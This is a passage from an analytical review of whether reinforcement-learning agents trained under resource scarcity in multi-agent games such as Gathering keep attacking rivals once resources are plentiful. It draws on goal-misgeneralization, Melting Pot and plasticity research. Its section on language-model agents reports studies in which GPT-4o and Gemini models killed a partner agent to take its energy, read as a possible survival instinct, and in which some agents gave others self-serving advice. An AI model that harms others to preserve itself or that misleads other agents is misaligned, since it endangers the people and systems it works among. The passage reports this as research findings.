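Agents can also fire heavily without benefiting at all. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) trains agents with built-in social preferences in Commons Harvest and reports that one version "collapses into beam fights" during a longer training run, while related versions stayed near the level they had reached. Those agents have different rewards from purely selfish ones, so the result is weak evidence about why selfish agents fire. Still, it means we can't safely infer from continued firing alone that the firing is protecting the apples.

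### Scarcity of the agents' own making

In the commons game, the agents cause the scarcity by learning to harvest, and then relieve it by learning to tag. Leibo and colleagues call this kind of process an "autocurriculum", in which each agent's learning changes the problem the others have to solve. This feedback makes the game a good model of a shared resource, but it prevents a clean test of how past scarcity affects an agent.

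Between the first and second plentiful phases, the agents went through a period of scarcity. They also got better at harvesting, probably learned to aim, explored less and began to face rivals that tagged. Any of these changes could make an agent fire more when apples are plentiful. Isolating the effect of scarcity would require a comparison group with equally skilled rivals and no history of scarcity, and Perolat and colleagues report no such group.

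They also report no run in which the beam became useless because apples stayed plentiful whatever the agents did. The run with the beam disabled suggests that the apples would have run out again if the twelve experienced agents had stopped tagging.

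## Tests of trained agents in changed conditions

The twelve agents in the commons game kept learning while the apples vanished and came back, so new experience could always correct their behavior. To test whether learned aggression persists, researchers have to fix the agents' weights before the conditions change. Nobody seems to have published a test that does this with agents trained on scarce apples, then makes apples plentiful and counts the shots, although the original Gathering study probably included such matches and reported their payoffs. Other researchers have changed the contents of a maze, an agent's partners or the size of its rewards, and their results bear on whether an agent trained under scarcity would keep firing.

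### One image from two worlds

A Gathering agent has no memory, so it assigns the same action values to an image with a rival ahead and two apples to one side whether or not the missing apples will soon return. With the invented figures used earlier, attacking gains about 1.6 apples if apples are scarce and loses about 2.5 if they are plentiful.

The agent's choice depends on its training. For situations that look alike, Q-learning arrives at roughly the average of what followed each action. If a share p of the agent's training experience with this image came from the scarce world, the learned advantage of attacking is about

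1.6p − 2.5(1 − p)

This is positive when p is above 0.61. An agent trained only under scarcity has a p of 1 and attacks, while one trained only in abundance has a p of 0 and does not. Moving the first agent to a plentiful world leaves p unchanged, because p describes the agent's past. Training in both worlds would not solve the problem for this image either, because the agent would still have to choose one response for both worlds.

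The agent would not necessarily fire as often as before. Suppose it fires on 5 per cent of the steps when few apples are in view, and never when many are. Under scarcity, few apples might be in view on 80 per cent of steps, which gives a beam-use rate of 0.04. In abundance, this might happen on only 10 per cent of steps, which gives a rate of 0.005. The rate falls by a factor of eight although the policy is the same. The agent still loses apples with every shot it fires in abundance, because even a bare patch soon refills.

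A large fall in the overall firing rate can therefore hide carry-over. In this example, the agent correctly holds its fire when it sees many apples but wrongly fires when it sees few, and the overall rate averages the two. A better measure would compare how often this agent and one trained in abundance fire when they see the same number of apples.

Memory could remove the ambiguity, because an agent that retains earlier images can detect how soon an apple reappears on an empty spot. If apples take 40 steps to return in the scarce version and five in the plentiful one, a single quick return is enough to tell the two apart. But the agent may still not use this information. If the respawn time never varied in training, no reward depended on it, and nothing taught the network not to fire after a quick return. Varying the respawn time between training episodes would teach this, but then the agent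 would no longer have trained only under scarcity.

### Keys that are no longer scarce

Research on single agents offers a precedent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and always worth picking up. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect keys, and tended to gather them all before it opened the last chest.

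Picking up a key in these mazes resembles tagging a rival in Gathering. Neither action earns a reward, but each is valuable in training because it makes later rewards possible. That value depends on a shortage of keys in the mazes and of apples in Gathering. Self-sustaining conflict cannot explain the extra keys, because the mazes contain no rival, and slow unlearning cannot explain them either, because the agent's weights were fixed. The result shows that a deep reinforcement-learning agent can carry over an unrewarded action into conditions where the action is no longer useful.

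The result with keys does not show how often the same would happen with attacks. An agent that collects an extra key loses only the steps needed to fetch it, whereas an agent that attacks among plentiful apples loses about 2.5 apples in the earlier example. The difference has no effect while the policy is fixed, because the agent no longer learns from its losses, but it would matter as soon as training resumed.

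*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses its title term for cases where a learned system performs well in training but competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. Competence distinguishes these cases from breakdown. For example, an agent that tracks and tags its rival in a field full of apples has kept its skill but uses it where it no longer helps, whereas one that fires at nothing because the screen looks unlike anything in its training has stopped working. Both could use the beam at the same rate, so an experimenter would also need to record how many shots hit.

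Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels of CoinRun, a platform game, where the coin it had to collect always lay at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. This happened less often if the coin lay elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels. By analogy, an agent in a scarce version of Gathering might carry over less aggression if its training included occasional moments of plenty, perhaps at the start of each episode before the agents have picked the first apples.

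### Unfamiliar partners

In a multi-agent game, the other agents are part of each agent's environment, so changing an agent's partners also changes its conditions. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built more than 80 tests on this idea in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Each test keeps the map and rules of a game in which the agents trained, but fills some of the places with agents they have never played with. The tested agents do not learn during the test, and their score is their own average reward, excluding the rewards of the unfamiliar agents.

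The game "Territory: Rooms" is the most relevant to aggression. Nine players start in separate rooms and earn rewards by claiming blocks of a resource, which also serve as walls. A claimed block gives no reward for the first 100 steps, then has a 1 per cent chance of giving one at each step. Players also carry a beam that permanently destroys a block in two hits and removes a player for the rest of the episode in one. Everything the removed player had claimed becomes free for others to take. Players can live peacefully by staying in their rooms, but a player that breaks into the next room may gain a lot. Once a player has left its room to invade another, its neighbours have a reason to invade the room it left.

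Leibo and colleagues used aggressive strangers in two of the tests. They trained these agents without any special reward, but beside others that they rewarded for extremely aggressive and destructive use of the beam. The strangers became fairly aggressive, although they still mainly pursued territory. One test places one stranger among eight of the agents under test, and the other places one agent under test among eight strangers. The table gives average rewards for three learning algorithms, for agents that acted at random and for agents that trained directly in the test.

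| Agents | With training partners | With one aggressor | Among eight aggressors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 236.3 | 186.4 | 27.3 |
| OPRE | 220.3 | 158.0 | 6.2 |
| V-MPO | 54.4 | 128.0 | 5.7 |
| Random actions | 10.4 | 9.1 | 1.8 |
| Trained in the test itself | – | 203.8 | 273.4 |

If each reward is worth 1, a block that a player claims immediately and holds throughout a 1,000-step episode yields about 9. The A3C agents' score with their training partners is then equivalent to holding about 26 blocks for the whole episode, and their score among eight aggressors to holding three. A single aggressor lowered the average score of the eight A3C agents by 49.9. Their combined loss was about 1.7 times what one of them scored with its training partners.

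A much higher score was possible among eight aggressors. An agent that trained in that test earned 273.4, ten times as much as the A3C agent and more than A3C agents earned among themselves. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the best strategy there is often to wait for a battle and then claim the territory of players that have been shot. The A3C agent evidently did not switch to anything as effective. Its neighbours in training were probably peaceful, since nine copies of a single A3C policy averaged 230.2, and an overly aggressive policy would do very badly against itself.

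These agents' networks had a form of memory, so they could in principle have used what their neighbours had done earlier in the episode. They still did not respond correctly to a situation that their training had apparently not contained. This is evidence that learned behavior can carry over into changed conditions, but the behavior that carried over was peaceful and the new setting was violent. An agent that learned aggression under scarcity would have to become more peaceful instead.

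The strangers are closer to that case. They learned to attack among extremely aggressive neighbours, and Leibo and colleagues then put them, with fixed weights, among milder ones. Continued attacks could be a leftover from training, or they could still increase the strangers' rewards, because a tag lasts for the rest of the episode and frees all of the victim's territory. Territory is limited, so the motive that earlier sections called greed remains even among mild neighbours. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the strangers with agents trained among mild neighbours from the start.

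Rewards also don't reliably show who attacked whom. The V-MPO agents scored more than twice as high when an aggressor replaced one of them. They may have fought among themselves in training, but the scores alone cannot show this. Melting Pot's games record each time one player hits another with a beam, and those records could be better evidence, but the published scores do not use them.

Peaceful habits also failed in Commons Harvest: Open, a 16-player version of the commons game. A3C agents trained on the group's average reward earned 51.2 each with their usual partners, 16.4 when two of the 16 players were strangers that fired often and harvested without restraint, and 5.5 when six were. A3C agents trained on their own rewards earned about 16 in all three cases, probably because they overharvested regardless of who else was present. The strangers both fired and took apples, so the fall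 combines two kinds of harm. Leibo and colleagues attribute similar falls in two other games to agents having practised only cooperation during training, which made them easy to exploit.

All of these tests change an agent's partners but not the supply of resources. It would be simple to change the supply and keep the partners the same. Melting Pot policies don't work across games with different images or actions, but shortening the respawn time changes neither, so a policy trained in scarce Gathering can play the plentiful version without modification.

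### Past training and present partners

An agent's behavior after a change may depend on its history, its current partners, or the combination of the two. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separated these influences by exchanging partners between groups with different training. Their agents can only stay in place or move left or right around a ring of 64 patches. Because the agents cannot attack, the study is relevant to how to test for persistence and to whether learned behavior persists in general, rather than to aggression specifically.

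The ring holds 448 cooperators, which produce a resource at a cost to themselves, and 192 defectors, which only consume it. Agents never change type. Each agent uses Q-learning to learn where to move, with a table that has an entry for each combination of 729 local situations and three actions. Richer patches attract agents, but crowding reduces everyone's reward. After 200 episodes, Zhang and Zhao froze the tables and measured how tightly the cooperators clustered. Their index divides the variance in the number of cooperators per patch by the mean. It is about 1 when cooperators are spread at random and higher when they cluster.

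Cooperators that had trained with randomly moving defectors reached an index of 24.7, compared with 7.9 when both types had learned together. The two groups of cooperators differed both in their training and in the defectors they faced in the test, so Zhang and Zhao also tested the other two combinations of training and defectors.

| Cooperators trained with | Tested with random defectors | Tested with learned defectors |
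|---|---|---|
| Random defectors | 24.7 | 45.6 |
| Learning defectors | 11.0 | 7.9 |

The first column shows the effect of training history. Both groups of cooperators faced random defectors in the test, yet one clustered more than twice as much as the other. Each row shows the effect of present partners. The same learned defectors raised clustering among cooperators that had never met such defectors and lowered it among those that had trained with them. The total reward of all agents, net of costs, fell from 1,759 to 883 when the cooperators had never met learned defectors. When they had trained with them, it went from 2,022 to 1,977, a change too small to distinguish from chance over ten training runs.

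If attacks in Gathering behave in a similar way, the amount of aggression that persists after scarcity ends would depend on the rival, so no single figure would describe it. An agent trained under scarcity might fire more often beside a rival that also trained under scarcity than beside one that trained in abundance, or the reverse. Testing two scarcity-trained agents together in a plentiful game would cover only one of these pairings.

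The cooperators' learned movement rules also show how a fixed policy can respond to plenty while keeping its old preference. When exactly one neighbouring patch was richer, cooperators trained with random defectors moved towards it with probability 0.71 from a poor patch, 0.61 from a middling one and 0.36 from a rich one. On rich patches they most often stayed put, but were still nearly twice as likely to move towards the richer neighbour as away from it. These agents observed the resource level and had trained at all three levels. A Gathering agent trained only under scarcity would have much less experience from which to learn to adjust its behaviour to the resource level.

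Part of the effect of training history came from stopping training early. When Zhang and Zhao continued training in a few runs, clustering among agents that had learned together increased, averaging 20.3 between episodes 1,400 and 1,600. The figure for cooperators with random defectors was 24.9 over the same episodes, so most of the original gap had closed. Differences between fixed policies can reflect how far learning had progressed as well as the training conditions, and this could also confound a comparison of scarcity-trained and abundance-trained agents.

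### Changed rewards

Studies of changing rewards might seem a more direct test, because a change in supply alters how much reward is available. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents that have learned to cooperate keep cooperating when the size of the rewards changes during training. One of their games is a version of Harvest with twelve agents, in which tagging an agent stops it from acting for 25 steps and earns the tagger no reward.

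Altmann and colleagues multiplied every reward by a factor and in some cases added a constant. At any given time, these numbers were the same for all agents. In one schedule, the factor rose steadily from 1 to 5 over 4,000 rounds of training. In another it decayed towards zero, in a third it rose in steps, and in the fourth it oscillated while shrinking. They mention varying supply and demand as one possible cause of such changes.

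Multiplying the rewards leaves the conflict between the agents intact. If the factor is c and the constant is b, greed becomes

(cT + b) − (cR + b) = c(T − R)

and fear becomes c(P − S) in the same way. Both keep their sign for any positive c. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Altmann and colleagues use, T, R, P and S are 0, −1, −2 and −3. Five times larger, they are 0, −5, −10 and −15, and defection still pays each player.

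In the earlier example, doubling the value of every apple would turn a gain of 1.6 from attacking into 3.2 and a loss of 2.5 into 5, but it could never turn the gain into the loss. Faster regrowth does, because an agent then picks as many apples beside its rival as it would alone. The study therefore tests whether cooperation survives when the reasons for defecting stay the same, whereas ending scarcity removes at least one of them.

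Its results are still useful as a warning about the scale of rewards. Several of the methods compared get agents to cooperate by having them reward or penalize one another. One of them, MATE, uses a token of fixed value. According to Altmann and colleagues, cooperation emerges only if the token is worth at least P − S and at least a third of T − R. With the original payoffs, P − S is 1, so a token worth 1 is just enough. When the rewards are five times larger, P − S is 5 and the same token is too small. In the experiments, MATE maintained its level of cooperation only in Harvest with steadily rising rewards. Cooperation fell in every other combination of game and reward schedule, sometimes below the level of agents that learned without such incentives.

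Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, a method that scales incentives with the rewards. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average reward and that reward, and the agents adjust their rewards accordingly. In a Prisoner's Dilemma this swaps the payoffs T and S, so an agent that exploits another receives the sucker's payoff. Over 20 runs in each setting, the first three schedules did not significantly change cooperation under DRIVE. The oscillating schedule caused brief dips in cooperation when the factor approached zero and the payoffs became almost equal.

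Agents without added incentives were unaffected by the schedules, because the learning method rescaled each round's total rewards to the same mean and spread. The Q-learning update given earlier does not rescale rewards. A switch from scarce to plentiful apples in Gathering would raise the agents' total reward several times over, and larger rewards mean larger prediction errors and larger changes to the network. If firing then rose or fell for a while, part of the change could come from the new scale of the values rather than the motive to attack.

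### Language-model agents

Some recent simulations replace reinforcement-learning agents with large language models, which receive a text description of their situation and reply with an action. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed pairs of these agents side by side on a grid without food. Each agent started with 20 units of energy, lost one or two with every step, and died at zero. An agent could share its energy or kill the other and take its energy, whereas tagging another agent in Gathering brings no direct reward.

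OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials under the standard instructions, and in 16.7 per cent when the instructions also said that it was a player in a simulation game. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro attacked in half of the trials under both sets of instructions. Gemini-2.5-Flash attacked in half of the trials under the standard instructions and in none when told it was in a game. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude-3.5-Haiku, shared energy in 83.3 per cent of trials under the standard instructions.

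All of these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials without the added sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still arise about 8 per cent of the time. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect genuine survival instincts, because they became rarer when the situation was only a game. The models may equally have produced whatever usually follows such a description in human writing. Newer models have since replaced the versions tested, which date from 2024 and 2025.

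The two-agent trials began and ended in scarcity, so they could not show whether attacks continue after food returns. The models' weights did not change during a trial, so past scarcity could influence an agent only through the text still in its context, which included its own notes from the last three steps. A Gathering agent would instead carry that influence in its stored action values.

Later results on scarcity are mixed. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave five small language models an energy budget, which they spent by generating text and renewed by answering exam questions. One version cut the questions available each round from 12 to six, and the smaller models proved unexpectedly resilient. Another added a low-energy way to sabotage other agents, which the models rarely chose, although agents with competitive instructions sometimes gave the others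 self-serving advice. The agents that could commit sabotage still had all 12 questions, so the experiment cannot show whether scarcity makes sabotage more common, or whether sabotage would stop once the questions returned.

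## How quickly a learned preference for attack fades

If training continues after scarcity ends, an agent keeps attacking only until learning reverses its preference for attack. No published study seems to have measured how long this takes in Gathering, but we can tell from the learning rules what would speed it up or slow it down.

The calculations below follow a single learning agent. Its rival does not learn and never shoots back, so attacking when apples are abundant is a mistake. The apple counts, learning rates and exploration strengths are invented for illustration.

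### What an attack is worth

In the earlier scarce example, removing a rival for 25 steps brings the attacker 0.1 extra apples per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is worth

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^24) ≈ 2.2 apples.

An agent that picks 0.1 apples per step forever has an expected discounted total of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 apples, so one successful tag raises that total by 22 per cent.

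In abundance, the agent picks 0.5 apples per step whether or not the rival is there, for an expected discounted total of 50. Firing takes one step, during which the agent picks nothing. This delays the same 50 apples by one step, so they are worth 0.99 × 50 = 49.5. The correct values of gathering and firing therefore differ by only 0.5, or 1 per cent.

A whole five-step attack still loses the agent about 2.5 apples, but an action value covers only one action followed by the best available behavior. The agent therefore faces the loss as five separate choices, and at each one the estimated value of the wrong action is only 1 per cent lower than that of the right one.

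The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and an alternative. According to *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026), errors of size Λ in an agent's action scores can change its choice only where the gap is at most 2Λ. In abundance, errors of 0.25, or half a per cent of the value the network is estimating, are therefore enough to change the choice. Under scarcity, the errors would have to reach 1.1, or 11 per cent. In experiments in *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015), the gap was central to how well agents performed when they chose the action with the highest estimated value.

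But estimation error alone doesn't explain aggression, because it could just as easily lead an agent to turn around or stand still, which also wastes a step. A deep Q-network computes all its action values from the same hidden units, and an error that shifts every value equally doesn't affect the choice. Agents that trained in very plentiful versions of Gathering from the start did not learn to attack, although their action gaps were presumably small too. An agent from a scarce game differs because its learned value for firing is already higher than its values for other actions when it enters the plentiful game.

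When the gap between two actions is small, an agent is more likely to confuse them but loses little by doing so (*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, 2014). An agent that wasted one step in twenty on shots would lose about 5 per cent of its apples, so someone looking only at its total reward would hardly notice that it was still attacking.

### How stored values change

Let Q(0) be the stored value of an action when conditions change, q its correct value in the new conditions, and a the learning rate. Each time the agent tries the action, the stored value moves a fraction a of the way towards q, so the remaining error shrinks to 1 − a of its previous size. After n tries,

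Q(n) = q + (Q(0) − q)(1 − a)^n

The formula assumes that each action has its own entry in a table, that its correct value stays the same, and that the values of later situations have already adjusted. In a neural network, one update changes many values at once, so the formula can show what the delay depends on but cannot predict how long it will be in Gathering.

The stored value of firing will probably rise in abundance. Suppose the agent arrives with stored values of 12 for firing and 10 for gathering when a rival is in front of it. The correct values in abundance are 49.5 and 50, so both stored values are far too low. After a shot, the agent finds many more apples than it expected, so the prediction error is positive and the value of firing goes up, although the shot did nothing to produce the apples. Only firing's lead over gathering shrinks. The table shows both changes for a learning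 rate of 0.1, assuming that the agent tries both actions equally often.

| Tries of each action | Value of firing | Value of gathering | Lead of firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 27.4 | 26.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 36.4 | 36.1 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 42.6 | 42.6 | −0.04 |
| 30 | 47.9 | 48.3 | −0.4 |

Gathering overtakes firing on the sixteenth try. More generally, if firing led by D when scarcity ended and its correct value is now d below that of gathering, the reversal takes about

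(1/a) ln(1 + D/d)

tries of each action. Because of the logarithm, the cost of a shot matters less than one might expect. Halving d from 0.5 to 0.25 adds only about six tries.

If the agent loses nothing by firing, d is zero and the lead shrinks without ever changing sign. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value would then keep firing at the same rate, however small the lead, until an estimation error made another action's value higher. This could happen in Gathering whenever the agent has no apple within reach and is only waiting for one to return.

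The formula also requires a constant learning rate. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* on artint.info explains that a constant rate gives more weight to recent experience, which lets the estimate track a change. An agent that averaged all its experience equally would lose its preference for attack much more slowly. If attack led by 2 under scarcity and trailed by 0.5 in abundance, the agent would need four tries in abundance to offset each try under scarcity, so 1,000 tries under scarcity would take 4,000 to offset.

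### Exploration, old experience and rare situations

An agent leaving scarcity is unlikely to try both actions equally often. If its stored values are 12 for firing and 10 for gathering, it fires. The first shot raises the value of firing to 15.75, so the agent fires again. The value of gathering stays at 10 until the agent tries it by chance. By then, the value of firing may be close to 49.5, and the agent would have to gather 42 times before the value of gathering exceeded it.

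In Gathering, random exploration produces any given action on only 1.25 per cent of steps. At that rate, an agent would need about 3,400 steps in this situation to try the action 42 times. If it encountered the situation ten times per episode, that would take more than 300 episodes.

This example is close to a worst case. The agent still gathers when no rival is in front of it, and those steps probably raise the network's value for gathering in similar images too. Several different movements can also lead to an apple. But the example shows why the end of scarcity is hard to learn from. In abundance, more reward follows almost any action, including a useless one. If firing instead led to less reward than before, each shot would lower the agent's estimate of firing's value, and the agent would soon try something else.

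Old experience causes a second delay. When apples become plentiful, all 100 episodes in a Gathering agent's store come from the scarce game. In the earlier example, where the same image appeared in both worlds, the agent attacked as long as more than 61 per cent of its experience with that image came from scarcity. If the image is equally common in both worlds, that share falls to 61 per cent after 39 episodes of abundance.

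The delay is longer for images that become rare. If few apples are in view on 80 per cent of steps under scarcity and 10 per cent in abundance, as in the earlier example, new examples of that view enter the store slowly and the balance tips after about 84 episodes. With the larger store of a million steps that Leibo and colleagues also tested, this delay would be about 840 episodes and the shorter one about 390. The longer delay is only 2 per cent of the 40,000 episodes in the original training runs, and no step from the scarce game can stay in the larger store for more than 1,000 episodes.

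*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that old samples do interfere in this way. The agents in the study learned a model of their environment from a store of past steps. After the reward changed, a large store kept supplying samples with the old reward, which made the model wrong. A smaller store cleared sooner, but the agents then forgot what they had learned about places they no longer visited. They adapted better when each new sample replaced the oldest sample from a similar situation instead of the oldest one overall. Gathering agents use the same kind of store but learn no such model, so extending this result to them is an inference.

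A third delay occurs in situations the agent rarely encounters after the change. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a grid with two exits worth 4 and 2. They then cut the first exit's reward to 1. For a time, they started every training episode in a small zone around that exit, and agents could leave the zone only by ending the episode. A model-free agent still headed for the devalued exit when it started elsewhere on the grid. It learned to prefer the other exit once training episodes again started from all over the grid.

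When apples are plentiful in Gathering, an agent rarely encounters a bare patch with a rival beside it, so a preference for firing in that situation could survive because the agent has few occasions to revise it. The preference would produce few shots while apples remained plentiful, but many if they ran short again. However, the model-free agent on the grid stored its values in a table, where unvisited entries don't change, whereas a network's values for unvisited situations can drift up or down as it learns about others.

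Wan and colleagues also warn that an agent may fail to adapt to any change in reward if its learning rate or exploration falls over time. In Gathering, restarting the exploration schedule when apples become plentiful would make the agent try every action again, and it would probably unlearn attacking much faster than if exploration stayed at its final level.

### Actor-critic learners

Other agents do not choose directly by action value. An actor-critic agent, such as the A3C agents in the Melting Pot tests, has two parts. The critic estimates action values, and the actor stores a probability for each action and gradually raises the probability of those with higher estimates. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the preference for one action over another changes according to

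dz/dt = D − hz

The preference for attack, z, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of attacking to the probability of gathering. The two are equally likely when z is 0, and attacking is about seven times as likely when z is 2. D is the value of attacking minus the value of gathering. The exploration strength, h, sets the size of the agent's bonus for keeping its choices random.

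The term −hz pulls every preference back towards zero, so a preference lasts only while a current advantage supports it. If D stays constant under scarcity, z settles at D/h, where the two terms cancel. When apples become plentiful and the advantage changes from D to −d, the solution is

z(t) = −d/h + ((D + d)/h) e^(−ht)

The preference reaches zero, and then reverses, after a time of

(1/h) ln(1 + D/d)

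This is the value learner's formula with h in place of the learning rate. The table shows its results for an advantage of 2 under scarcity and a disadvantage of 0.5 in abundance, for an agent that chooses only between attacking and gathering. One unit of time is 1 divided by the actor's learning rate, so at a rate of 0.001, a time of 16 means 16,000 updates.

| Exploration strength (h) | Chance of attacking under scarcity | Time until the preference reverses | Final chance of attacking in abundance |
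|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 1.6 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 3.2 | 27% |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | 6.4 | 12% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 16.1 | 0.7% |

With strong exploration, the preference reverses quickly, but the agent still attacks often because the reward it loses by attacking is small compared with the bonus for randomness. An agent trained in abundance from the start would end up with the same chance of attacking, so these remaining attacks do not come from past scarcity.

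Without exploration, the preference does not decay on its own. It grows by D per unit of time under scarcity, reaching DT after time T. In abundance it falls by d per unit of time, so it takes DT/d to reach zero. With the same numbers, this is four times as long as the training under scarcity, so an agent trained under scarcity for 40 million steps would need 160 million more. If attacking became neutral (d = 0), the preference would never fade. With exploration, if attacking is neutral, the preference halves every 0.69/h units of time, approaching indifference but never reversing.

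*Unifying Value Iteration, Advantage Learning, and Dynamic Policy Programming* (2017) gives a small experimental example of accumulated preferences in value learners. It studies methods that widen the action gap by lowering the values of inferior actions. At the most extreme setting, these values fall without limit. An agent that started from a poor policy at this setting was slow to switch, apparently because it had devalued the better action for so long. A more moderate setting worked better. Widening the gap could protect a Gathering agent from the 1 per cent problem in abundance, but at the extreme it would also make a preference learned under scarcity harder to reverse.

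The formulas for actor-critic agents rest on strong assumptions. D must change at once when apples become plentiful and then stay constant, and the critic must learn much faster than the actor, so that the critic's estimates are always accurate. In the full model of Geng and colleagues, D instead depends on every agent's policy, and exploration can also help two players return to cooperation.

The critic is least likely to be accurate when the preference for attack is strongest, because it learns about an action only when the agent takes it. With h at 0.1, an agent under scarcity would gather about twice in a billion choices. When apples became plentiful, its shots would raise the critic's value for attacking towards 49.5, while the value for gathering stayed near 10. The estimated advantage of attacking would grow from 2 to almost 40, so the preference would strengthen before it weakened.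 The formula would then greatly underestimate the delay.

### Loss of plasticity

All these estimates assume that an agent learns as well after long training as it did at the start, which is not always true of deep networks. *AltNet* (2025) describes a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves its performance less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialized network's, and notes that the precise cause remains unknown.

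Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that training too heavily on early experience can badly impair later learning. They trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. The agent collected its first 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on those points alone, and then trained normally. It had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

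In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly, but a new agent that started with the first agent's stored experience quickly approached the best possible performance. The first agent's network had therefore failed to learn from data that were good enough. Periodically re-initializing some or all of a network's layers, while keeping the stored experience, improved average performance across several methods. The benefit was largest for agents that made many updates per step, and on some tasks there was none.

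The case of an agent leaving a scarce game of Gathering is less extreme, because it has learned from millions of varied steps rather than a hundred, and its store of past steps replaces old ones with new ones. A closer comparison would require the number of updates the agents made per step, which Leibo and colleagues don't state.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated ant to walk and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. With PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, the ant did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. With a specially tuned version of PPO, its performance declined seriously only after the first two changes. Even when friction never changed, the ant trained with standard PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed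 in every episode.

Earlier training can also help at first. Dohare and colleagues taught an image-recognition network new categories five at a time and compared it with networks trained from scratch on the same categories. The network with earlier training was more accurate until it had learned about 40 categories, and it did not fall 5 per cent behind until it had learned 100. A single change from scarcity to abundance therefore does not necessarily slow learning.

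The Gathering agents trained for 40 million steps, twice as long as the ant took to fail completely. Leibo and colleagues report no such collapse, but persistent or increasing beam use shows only that the agents retained a behavior, not that they could still learn a new one. The commons game offers better evidence, because its agents gave up tagging early in training and learned to use it again after about 1,500 episodes, or 1.5 million steps, so their preferences could still change at that point.

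Loss of plasticity would prolong attacks only if the agent still aimed well but failed to revise its estimate of the value of firing. The ant lost the ability to walk, and a Gathering agent with a similar problem might aim badly and collect few apples.

The 1 per cent gap makes it more plausible that a loss of plasticity would slow unlearning. When apples become plentiful, the network has to raise its values about fivefold and also learn a small difference between them. *AltNet* cites earlier work in which networks gradually lost the capacity to fit changing targets, even within one task. A network that had lost a moderate amount of this capacity might learn the large rise but not the small difference, and so still rank firing above gathering. No experiment seems to have tested this. The research on plasticity suggests that slower unlearning is possible in Gathering, particularly after very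 long training, but does not predict it for a single change.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found that plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training, so doubling the time under scarcity might not double the loss. Random noise accelerated the loss in harder tasks but helped preserve plasticity in easier ones. A rival's unpredictable movements could resemble such noise, but it isn't clear which effect they would have in Gathering.

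*Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines agents that train first on a fixed set of data and then adapt through live experience, a sequence similar to scarcity followed by abundance. It finds that agents lose plasticity after the first stage, and proposes restoring it by training a partly fresh network to imitate the old policy. Doing this with an agent trained in a scarce game would also copy its attacks. The new network might learn faster, but it would start with the same preference for attack and have to unlearn it.

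How suddenly scarcity ends may matter too. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that existing research on plasticity assumes abrupt changes, and argues that gradual change reduces the loss of plasticity. If apples returned gradually in Gathering, the agent might retain more of its ability to learn, but it would also have good reason to attack for longer. At the middling supply in the earlier example, removing a rival for 25 steps still gained the attacker about 0.5 apples.

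## When rivals keep each other aggressive

The delays calculated so far assume a rival that never shoots back. But two agents that learned to fight under scarcity still face each other when apples become plentiful. Each has a rival that shoots back, so each may have a good reason to keep firing, however quickly it learns.

### Fear without greed

In the plentiful example, an agent gains no extra apples by removing its rival, so the greed motive is gone. But if the rival removes the agent for 25 steps, the agent loses the 12.5 apples it would have picked at 0.5 per step. Under scarcity, where it picks 0.1 apples per step, it loses only 2.5 apples from the same removal.

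An agent can protect itself by tagging its rival first, because a tagged rival cannot fire while out of play. The agent gives up 2.5 apples during the five steps it spends aiming, and would lose 12.5 apples if it were tagged. Ignoring discounting, it therefore gains more apples than it loses by attacking if the attack lowers its chance of being tagged by more than 2.5/12.5, or one fifth. An agent with no history of scarcity would also have reason to fire at a rival this dangerous, so these attacks can be explained without a habit learned under scarcity.

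The figure of one fifth is five steps of aiming divided by 25 steps of removal. It is the same at every level of supply, because the agent misses apples at its usual picking rate both while aiming and while removed. Plentiful apples therefore don't weaken the case for self-defence. Shorter removals would weaken it, and if a removal lasted only five steps, the agent would lose as many apples by tagging the rival first as by being tagged.

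According to Leibo and colleagues, fear arises in Gathering because an agent that shoots back gains time alone. When apples are plentiful, the agent collects no extra apples in that time, but nobody can tag it.

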